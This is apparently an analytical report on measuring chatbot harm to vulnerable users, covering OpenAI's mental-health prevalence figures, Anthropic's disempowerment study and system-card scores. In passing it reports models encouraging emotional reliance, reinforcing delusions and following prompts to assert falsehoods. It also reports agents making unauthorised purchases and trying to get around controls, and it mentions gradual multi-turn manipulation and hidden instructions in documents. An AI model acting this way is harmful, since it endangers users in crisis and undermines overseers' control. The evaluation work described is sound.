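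A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose a hospital publishes statistics without a certain woman's record, and there is a 1% chance that an insurer will read them and refuse to cover her. Including her record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. This is true however unusual she is and whatever the other records contain, because the bound holds for every pair of databases that differ by one person's record.

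Suppose the hospital publishes the number of its patients with some disease. One person can change the count by at most 1. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^0.1 with each step of 1 away from zero. Changing the true count by 1 therefore changes the probability of any published result by at most that factor. The noise moves the count up or down by about 10 patients on average, which hardly matters for a count of 50,000 but is twice as large as a count of 5.

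Each further publication weakens the guarantee, as an attacker's repeated attempts do. Ten such publications can have a combined ε of 1, which would let a 1% chance rise to 2.7%, so the hospital has to limit the total ε. The guarantee also covers only the effect of the woman's own record. If the statistics show that smokers get more cancer, an insurer can charge her more for smoking even if the hospital left her record out.

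All this works because the hospital knows the most that one record can change the count and can choose noise that hides a change of that size. A chatbot's developer can't do the same for harm, because nobody knows a useful limit on how much one message can change the harmfulness of a reply, and adding random words to a dangerous reply doesn't make it safe. The developer could instead restrict what the chatbot writes, for instance by sending the same vetted message to every user in crisis. That would guarantee the text those users receive only if the system recognised every crisis, and they would lose most of what makes a chatbot useful.

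### Judging privacy by the most exposed person

Differential privacy usually makes a trained model less accurate, so researchers have also proposed defences without a proof. They test these with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers used to score the attacks by average accuracy.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. An attack that is always right about 1% of people and no better than a coin toss on the rest is only 50.5% accurate, but that 1% have no privacy left. The paper proposed measuring how many members an attack finds while misidentifying very few non-members, such as 0.1% or fewer. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, and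 the paper's own attack was ten times as powerful. By 2023, *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* referred to a growing consensus that average accuracy was not a meaningful measure.

Even the newer measure is usually an average over all the records in a dataset. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr instead measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. They tested five defences and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five could compete with well-tuned differentially private training, even when that training used too little noise for its formal guarantee to be meaningful.

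A chatbot developer could report the harm rate for the worst-affected simulated users alongside the average. The worst-affected group's rate would be a better estimate of a vulnerable user's risk, but not a guarantee, because real users may be more exposed than any the developer simulated.

### Bounds for one prompt

A researcher can calculate the exact probability that a language model will give a particular reply to a prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this to bound the chance that one model, with fixed settings, gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. They add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. This total is a proven lower bound, because any harmful replies they miss would only add to it.

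In experiments with four prompts on small open models, the lower bounds on the chance of a harmful reply ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. A positive lower bound proves that a harmful reply is possible, but a lower bound can't show that the model is safe, because the true chance could be much higher.

A vulnerable user needs an upper bound on the chance of a harmful reply. For this, Nazeri and colleagues have only ordinary sampling, which gives a bound with 95% confidence instead of certainty. None of the sampled replies in these experiments was harmful, yet the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, which correspond to 95 and 11 replies per test. By the same formula, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 harmless replies to a single prompt.

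Both bounds depend on an automated or human checker that decides which replies are harmful. In three of the four experiments, the checker was a list of forbidden terms. The proof also assumes that a reply stays harmful once harmful text has appeared, even if a warning or correction follows. The method needs access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model has but most outsiders don't.

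The results apply only to the settings tested. For one prompt, making the model's word choices more random raised the lower bound by about twenty orders of magnitude, though the bound remained tiny. Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds that cover many prompts to future work. Each new message in a conversation creates a new prompt, so both bounds would have to be recalculated before each reply.

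## Measurements from real conversations

Recalculating a safety bound before every reply is impractical for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Its developer can instead grade a sample of real conversations and count the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such counts relevant to vulnerable users.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of three kinds of trouble, and how much an update to GPT-5, then the default model, had reduced undesired replies in conversations with those signs.

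| | Users active in a given week | Messages | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% |

One user can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

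The columns can be compared in the other two rows. If the users counted there send as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and one in five shows heightened attachment. The fractions are smaller if they send more. Most of their messages therefore look ordinary, and a grader who reads only one of these won't know that its writer is in trouble.

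Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That gives about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

### The rate for people in crisis

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say what share of replies to vulnerable users are bad, which is the rate such a user needs. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. She would get about one bad reply in 14 in the first case and one in 1,400 in the second. The measure also counts every reply that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so it doesn't separate clumsy replies from dangerous ones.

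The announcement and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give absolute scores only on deliberately hard tests, like those in the Astra system card, so the scores aren't rates for ordinary use. The tests are also an unreliable guide to the size of the improvement. The table compares the fall in bad replies on three measures. The test column is calculated from the published scores.

| | Real traffic | Hard tests | Clinicians' ratings |
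|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | about 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 44% to 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | about 95% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, on 500 to 700 difficult conversations in each category.

A selection effect probably explains part of the 90% and 95% figures, because those two tests were new and targeted the existing models' weaknesses. A test built from a model's known failures makes that model look worse than it usually is, which exaggerates its successor's improvement.

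Even a published conditional rate would depend on who graded the replies. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree on about a quarter of replies, a reported failure rate of 1% mostly reflects how strict the grader was.

### The nearest later figure

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published absolute rates from real traffic to check their forecasts. Per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, graders found 3.7 bad replies about self-harm, 5.2 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 that encouraged emotional reliance.

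These are shares of all the replies in the sample, including replies to unrelated requests, such as for a recipe. Dividing them by the October prevalences does not give valid conditional rates, because the result for emotional reliance is an impossible 107% (32.1 bad replies against 30 relevant messages per 100,000). The same calculation gives about 7% for self-harm (3.7 against 50) and 52% for psychosis and mania (5.2 against 10).

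The division is invalid because the two sets of figures cover different traffic and their graders looked for different things. The October figures cover ChatGPT in general, while the later ones cover only the Thinking models and a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. A reply that encourages dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it would count among the 32.1 but not among the 30. The 7% and 52% come from the same mismatched figures, so they are no more reliable than the 107%.

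A larger random sample would be an inefficient way to measure the failure rate within a rare type of conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its forecasting method at behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages. One in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered 5% of these badly, the failures would be 1 in 200,000 of all messages, which is the method's limit. To show a failure rate well below 5% in these conversations, a developer would have to search for them and grade those.

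### From a week to a year

OpenAI's shares of users cover one week and don't determine the share over a year. If the same people use ChatGPT all year, and the same 0.15% of them show suicidal intent every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%.

Now suppose each week's 0.15% is an independent random sample of users. A user's chance of staying out of the group for 52 weeks is 0.9985^52, or about 92.5%, so about 7.5% of users are in it at least once during the year. Out of 800 million users, that is about 60 million people, compared with 1.2 million in the first case. If half of each week's group were permanent members and the other half random, the yearly share would be about 3.9%.

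A user's risk depends on how many weeks they spend in crisis. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of at least one bad reply in each week of crisis, independently of other weeks. Someone in crisis for one week has a 2% risk, while someone in crisis all year has a 65% risk. For a given total number of crisis weeks, the expected number with a bad reply is the same whether those weeks are spread across many users or concentrated in a few. OpenAI could find out how concentrated they are only by following accounts over time.

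Comparisons with outside statistics need the same care. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week, and thoughts as well as plans, so we can infer little from the gap about whether ChatGPT's users are better or worse off than other people.

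### Detecting rare conditions

A prevalence estimate also depends on the detector used to find cases. A detector's recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other messages that it does not flag, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. A detector can have high recall and specificity but low precision if real cases are rare.

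Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is run on a million messages, of which 100 show signs of psychosis, the same rate as OpenAI's 0.01%. The detector flags 99 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right, so its precision is about 1%. OpenAI describes this problem in a footnote and accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, but doesn't report precision or recall for its own system.

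Counting the flags alone would put the prevalence at 1%, a hundred times too high. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can subtract the expected false alarms, but the result is extremely sensitive to those rates. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99% and it is really 98.99%, the corrected estimate doubles to 0.02%. If it is really 99.01%, the estimate falls to about zero. OpenAI presumably has this sensitivity in mind when it warns that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on its numbers.

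People can check the flags instead, which removes the false alarms but not the missed cases. In the example, finding the one missed message would mean reading about 990,000 unflagged ones. Human review is already scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

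Poor precision would also distort a conditional rate. If the model replies badly to 10% of the real cases and to nobody else, about 10 of the 10,098 flagged messages get bad replies, so the apparent rate is 0.1%, a hundredth of the true one. Missed cases could lower the figure too. The chatbot may miss the same subtle distress that the detector misses, and some of the worst replies would then go uncounted.

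Outsiders have a little evidence about how well detection works, though it concerns alerts to parents rather than prevalence estimates. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts.

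OpenAI disputes the result, saying that a link between accounts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. It said the only accounts to trigger alerts already contained several weeks of sensitive conversations.

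If 13 accounts had working links and none produced an alert, one could be 95% confident that the system catches at most about a fifth of such cases. But the parties disagree about how many links were working. An alert may also need stronger evidence than a flag in a statistical survey, because a false alarm to a parent can also do harm.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million consumer conversations does more to relate risk to the user's state. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an AI leads users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these outcomes.

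A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. It also rated four traits of the user's side of the conversation:

- vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or social isolation
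- emotional attachment to the AI
- reliance on it to function from day to day
- a tendency to treat it as an authority, which in severe cases meant calling it "Master"

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two fell between 0.01% and 0.1%. Severe vulnerability was more common still, at about one conversation in 300. Users showed signs of having acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgement, but such cases would be hard to spot in a single transcript.

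The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and below 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations and lowered the overall average, so that average would be badly misleading for a company that builds a relationship adviser on Claude.

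Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was generally more common at higher levels of each of the four traits, and it rose most steadily with vulnerability and reliance. In conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual disempowerment were also more common among users with these traits, especially those who were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

The overall figures alone can't show how often conversations with severely vulnerable users have severe potential for false beliefs. That rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the conversations with severe potential for false beliefs involved such users, to about 23%, if all of them did. Sharma and colleagues report rates at each level of each trait, a kind of breakdown missing from OpenAI's announcement.

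The association is hard to interpret, though, because the same model rated the user and the risk from the same transcript, so its rating of one could have influenced its rating of the other. Some of the scales also overlap. For example, a severe rating for moral judgement requires the user to systematically hand moral decisions to the AI, which is close to the definition of reliance. And because the ratings cover conversations rather than users, the results don't show whether a few users account for most of the severe cases.

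Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human label. This standard is loose for the severe category because "severe" and "moderate" count as agreeing. If moderate cases were five times as common as severe ones, wrongly rating a tenth of them severe would raise the severe count by half. The first filter also removed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the second stage.

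Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that different people may have been giving feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who waited for complaints would miss many of these cases, because users are often pleased at the time.

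### The dispute over regular disclosure

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has called on AI companies to disclose more about their effects on mental health. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning that these companies tend to publish material suggesting they have the problem under control. Platformer welcomed the October figures and hoped for an update within six months or a year showing whether the harms had become less common.

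OpenAI said in October that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved and its users' behaviour changed. It also said that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

Since then, OpenAI has mostly published benchmarks, simulations and relative safety claims rather than new measurements from real conversations. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported 900 million weekly users and new tests with simulated conversations, but no new prevalence figures. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test built by more than 80 mental health experts. That month OpenAI also described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as safer than its predecessor on challenging requests, which is again a relative claim about hard cases. In the October system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and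 GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the mental health entries in the table of contents are benchmarks and simulations.

Outside evaluators have had some access to real data. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research group Transluce anonymised information about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots. Transluce used it to make more than 50,000 simulated conversations realistic. Because the conversations were simulated, the results are still test scores.

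The newest figures from real use come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure exposure, not how the model behaved. The 2% figure is more useful for judging individual risk, because it could mean up to 20,000 people in every million teenagers, and OpenAI has said its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

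Changing definitions make rates hard to compare over time, but a company can address this by applying the old and new definitions to the same week of conversations and publishing both results. OpenAI has already produced a consistent series. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026, and the rate of bad replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 per 100,000 to 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7.

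The same data count somewhat against Adler's suspicion that companies publish only flattering results. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and OpenAI published the increase. The data also strengthen the case for publishing regularly. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, so a company that reports a single week could make a model look better or worse by choosing which week to report.

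## Tests of one model in different deployments

The figures from real conversations describe ChatGPT and Claude as their developers run them, not the products that other companies build on the models. Controlled tests can show how much a product's system prompt matters. If a developer gives the same test prompts to one model in two configurations, differences between users can't explain a gap in the scores.

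### The same model with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports many of its results both for the API with no system prompt and for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, with a near-final version of its system prompt. In tests with a single harmful request, the model replied harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% on claude.ai.

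The failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, which differ by a factor of 11 even though the two scores look close. Allowing for sampling error, the factor is probably between 9 and 14. The table gives failure rates calculated from the published scores for Fable 5.1 and three other Claude models.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11.3 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7 |
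| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 |

For a company choosing between models, their ranking matters as much as the ratios, and it can change between deployments. Fable 5.1 has about a third as many failures as Opus 5 on claude.ai, but almost one and a half times as many through the API. A company that chose Fable 5.1 for its claude.ai score and then used it through the API without a system prompt would have the model with the most failures of the four.

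The system prompt on claude.ai makes Fable 5.1 slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model never refused these requests through the API, but refused 0.34% of them on claude.ai, or about one in 300.

### Averages over sixteen policy areas

The single-request test covers 16 policy areas, and graders mark a reply harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm requested. Anthropic says it grades this test conservatively, to catch more kinds of failure. In one case, the model refused to name a drug dose for injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many failed replies discouraged drug use, so 5.33% isn't the share of replies that would have hurt someone.

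The overall rate also conceals large differences between areas. These are the failure rates for the areas that Anthropic reports separately:

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0% |
| Disordered eating | 4.31% | 0.57% |
| All 16 areas | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Failure rates in all three areas are below the API average, so rates in some other areas must be well above it. One of these is illegal drugs. Fable 5.1's overall API score is 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of this gap to drugs. If the 16 areas have equal numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1's drugs score must be more than 13 points below Opus 5's, because drugs account for more than half of the 1.67-point gap. Fable 5.1 would then fail on at least 13% of drug requests, more than 100 times its failure rate for child safety.

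The card's 5.33% is much too low for a company that runs an addiction service and may be much too high for one that runs a children's charity.

A high child-safety score doesn't show that the model treats a child well, because the test is largely about requests whose answers would help someone abuse or exploit children. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults and requires companies that serve minors to add their own safeguards.

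### Whole conversations

A model that refuses a blunt request can still comply over a longer conversation. To test for this, Anthropic's policy experts describe each simulated user's character, aims and tactics in a specification. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays the user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards harm. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

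| | Single requests, API | Whole conversations, API | Whole conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 88% (±6) |

Each subject has its own grading rubric, so the 60% for self-harm and the 90% for elections don't show that the model handles elections better.

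The fall from 99.30% to 60% is too large to be explained by length alone. If each reply had an independent 0.70% chance of failing, a conversation would need about 73 replies to reach a 40% chance of at least one failure. The simulated user's persistence and the stricter standard probably each explain part of the rest. On single requests, the model only has to avoid facilitating harm. In conversations, Anthropic's reviewers also objected when it acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people. The failed 40% therefore probably include many conversations with a badly judged sentence and fewer with dangerous advice, but the score doesn't separate them.

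On claude.ai, the system prompt cut the failure rate for self-harm conversations from 40% to 6% but made no clear difference to conversations about elections. So a company can't assume that the elevenfold improvement on single requests will hold for the subject its own product covers.

One commentator, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, judged the model's everyday safety a little worse on single requests but "basically fine". That verdict is reasonable for claude.ai, but it is harder to defend for a company that offers the model without a system prompt to people in distress, since two in five of the simulated conversations went wrong.

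### What the margins of error cover

The ± figures appear to be 95% confidence intervals, which span about two standard errors on either side of a score. The election test has 300 harmful prompts, so a score of 99.67% means that Fable 5.1 failed on one. The standard error of that score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.33 percentage points, and Anthropic gives the margin as ±0.66, which is twice that.

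This gives a rough size for the other tests. A margin of 14 points around 60% corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, and a margin of 7 points around 94% to about 44. Tests this small can reliably detect only large differences. The gap between claude.ai and the API on self-harm is 34 points, with a margin of about 16, so it is almost certainly real. The gap between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Mythos 5, which scored 54% through the API, is 6 points with a margin of about 20, so it could easily be due to chance.

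Margins of this kind are unreliable near 100%, and here 94% plus 7 points gives an impossible 101%. If the model passed 44 conversations out of 47, a method better suited to small samples gives a range of about 83% to 98% for its true score. The failure rate on claude.ai could then be between about 2% and 17%, which is a wide range for a company planning a service for people in crisis.

Perfect scores are printed without a margin of error. Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 100% of the self-harm conversations on claude.ai, but if there were 47 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on its failure rate, the same as the rate measured for Fable 5.1.

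All these calculations assume that the conversations are independent, and they may not be. Anthropic's new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake online citizens, generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If all 160 conversations were independent, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If the ten conversations from a scenario always turned out the same way, the test would have only 16 independent results, and the margin would be about 15 points.

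### From test scores to a company's traffic

The 5.33% failure rate covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't mean that one reply in 19 is harmful in ordinary use. To estimate how often ordinary use produces harmful replies, a company has to multiply the failure rate by the share of messages it receives that are harmful requests.

Suppose one message in 2,000 to a general office assistant resembles the test prompts. With no system prompt, the assistant would give a failing reply to about one message in 37,500. With Anthropic's prompt and the claude.ai failure rate, it would fail on about one in 425,000. Now suppose an addiction service uses the same model, also with no system prompt, and one in ten of its messages resembles the test's drug requests. At a failure rate of 13%, about one in 75 of all its messages would get a failing reply, which is 500 times the office assistant's rate with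 no system prompt.

These estimates would be too high if the company's users wrote easier prompts than Anthropic's testers did, and too low if they wrote harder ones. The tests also leave out some of the protection users normally have, because Anthropic ran them without its real-time monitoring. OpenAI likewise tests GPT-6 Astra's replies to challenging prompts without the safeguards that surround the model in production. Testing this way makes sense for finding out how the model itself behaves, but the scores are a poor guide to how a finished product behaves.

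A company can't assume that its product has the same safeguards around the model as the developer's own apps. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about the successor to Fable 5.1, most Claude apps automatically pass flagged questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. Companies using the API have to set up this fallback themselves. When the fallback is used, a different model writes the reply, so the new model's score doesn't apply to that reply.

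OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with its protections for that age group switched on, so the scores apply only to teenagers known or predicted to be under 18. A company that neither asks for nor can predict its users' ages would have to test the model without those protections.

### A company's own instructions

Most companies write a system prompt, so their products match neither of Anthropic's configurations. Such a product would not necessarily score between the two. Safety instructions would probably help, but other instructions could make the model less safe than it is with no system prompt.

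Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert low-harm claims it knew to be false. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In tests on violent extremism, it was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist after the user described the request as academic or historical. A company that tells the model to stay in character, or that all its customers are qualified professionals, could unintentionally exploit the same weaknesses.

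Anthropic publishes the claude.ai prompt, so a company could copy the parts that concern safety. Anthropic also recommends comparable safeguards to API developers whose users may be in distress. But it revised the prompt before launch to correct faults in this particular model, including a tendency to describe self-harm as effective, and the revision only partly worked. If Anthropic used the test conversations to improve the prompt, the 94% would also be somewhat too high. Copied instructions may have less effect alongside a company's other instructions, which may conflict with them.

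A small test can at least show whether a product behaves more like claude.ai or the bare model. Suppose a company could run 20 of Anthropic's self-harm scenarios on its product, and set the passing mark at 17 appropriate conversations or more. A product with a true score of 94% would pass about 97% of the time, while one with a true score of 60% would pass less than 2% of the time.

In practice, the company would write its own scenarios, which could be easier or harder than Anthropic's, so it should also run them on the bare model. A score of 90% is reassuring if the bare model scores 50% on the same conversations, but it gives little information about the effect of the company's instructions if the bare model also scores 90%. Twenty conversations are far too few to measure a rare failure. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%.

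### Scores by message and by conversation

A company might also compare Anthropic's model with OpenAI's for a mental health service. Both developers simulate conversations with people in distress, but OpenAI grades each reply and reports the share that were safe, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations without a lapse. Two models that behave identically can therefore get very different scores.

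In a hypothetical test of 1,000 conversations with 20 replies each, 98% of the replies are safe and 400 are unsafe. The share of conversations with no unsafe replies would be 60% if each of the 400 fell in a different conversation, but 98% if they filled 20 conversations completely.

| | Safe replies | Conversations appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies spread as widely as possible | 98% | 60% |
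| Unsafe replies independent of each other | 98% | 67% |
| Unsafe replies in as few conversations as possible | 98% | 98% |

A model that scores 98% by message could therefore score 60% by conversation, the same as Fable 5.1. The range of possible conversation scores widens as conversations get longer. With 50 replies per conversation and the same 98% by message, between 0% and 98% of conversations could be free of failures.

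To convert one score into the other, a company would need to know the length of each conversation and the number of failures in it. It still couldn't compare the models fairly, because the developers use different simulated users and different standards for an acceptable reply. It would have to run both models through the same conversations and grade the replies by the same standard.

Whether the share of conversations or the share of replies with a failure matters more depends on the service. For serious failures, the share of conversations is closer to the user's risk, because someone who receives one dangerous reply among 20 may act on it. The share of replies is more informative for milder faults, such as a cold or preachy tone, since one lapse in a long conversation may do little damage.

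### Models that act

Many companies now use models as agents that write code, operate a computer or carry out tasks in connected services. A model's score in chat is weak evidence of how it will behave in these uses. Anthropic tests agents separately, and the table shows how often four models refused malicious requests in two kinds of work. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 are the same models as Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, respectively, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

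| | Coding agent | Agent operating a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 93.8% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests as a coding agent and the most when operating a computer. A single score for "agents" would hide this difference. The ranking is less certain than it looks, though, because Anthropic used only 61 malicious coding requests, running each ten times. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 equals about four requests, and a different set of requests could have narrowed or widened it considerably.

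Agents can also do damage without a malicious request. OpenAI simulated professional computer work and web browsing to look for such cases, including unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and attempts to get around controls. It found Astra significantly less likely to take such actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's product may be exposed to only one of these types of harm, so the type matters more to the company than a lower total.

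The type of harm also determines how much a company's own rules can help. Suppose an agent causes harm in 40 of 1,000 simulated tasks. In 25 it buys something without permission, in five it deletes data, and in ten it opens files it doesn't need. Requiring a person to confirm every purchase and deletion could prevent up to 30 of the 40, cutting the harm rate from 4% to 1%. The reduction would be smaller if staff approved requests without reading them. A hospital whose agent only reads patient records would gain nothing from the rule, because the only one of these harms its agent can cause is opening files it doesn't need.

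### Languages, documents and fine-tuning

Anthropic ran its single-request tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and the overall score combines all seven. The company acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A company that serves only Hindi speakers would therefore need the Hindi figure, which could differ from the overall one. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean 37% in one language and zero in the other six, though a split that extreme is unlikely.

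This test doesn't cover the depressed 16-year-old who writes in Portuguese. She is also too young for claude.ai, so she would have to use the model through another company's product, where the claude.ai score of 94% may not hold.

Many business products also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Anthropic's API tests contain no company instructions or material. The added text could make the model's answers more or less harmful. A model that refuses to name a drug dose from memory might quote one from a clinic's manual, but a good manual might also supply a warning that the model would have left out. Documents from outside the company can also contain hidden instructions, which attackers use to take control of agents. A company could measure the effect of ordinary documents by running the same harmful requests with and without them.

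Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a company's own examples. Anthropic's scores apply to the final version it tested, so they don't carry over to a fine-tuned copy. Training can weaken a model's refusals, and developers sometimes do this on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which the company uses to find out what the model could do for someone running a covert influence campaign. A business that trains a model to be more obliging towards customers has a different aim, but it should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

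This check requires more prompts when the original model is safer. If fine-tuning doubles the failure rate from 5.33% to 10.66%, a company needs to test each version on about 400 harmful prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate doubles from 0.47% to 0.94%, the company needs about 5,000 prompts per version. A test of a few hundred prompts could easily miss a doubling in a product that started out as safe as claude.ai.

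### New versions

A company's results can also change when the developer replaces the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), about ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card appeared. The new model has its own system card, and a company that switches to it can't rely on the old scores.

An upgrade can leave the overall score almost unchanged and still make some products less safe. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5 on its standard safety tests, but in tests of whole conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance. The decline would affect a company that offers searches for people's addresses more than the improvement would.

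A company can't reliably find such changes by comparing the new card with the old one, because developers also revise the tests. Anthropic notes that routine updates made earlier models' scores in the Fable 5.1 card differ from those it first published. A company can compare models within one card, where the developer has applied the same version of the test to all of them. To compare the old and new models in its own product, it would have to keep a fixed set of conversations and run both models through them with its own instructions, documents and tools.

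## Experiments that vary the user

The system-card tests compare one model in different products. Researchers can also keep the model the same and change who is asking, or how much they tell the model and the grader about that person.

### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money. They used about 2,700 Reddit posts to produce 48 questions that almost anyone might ask, six on each of eight themes such as managing debt. Healthcare and financial advice professionals invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, and the researchers kept three at each level for each theme, 72 in all. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

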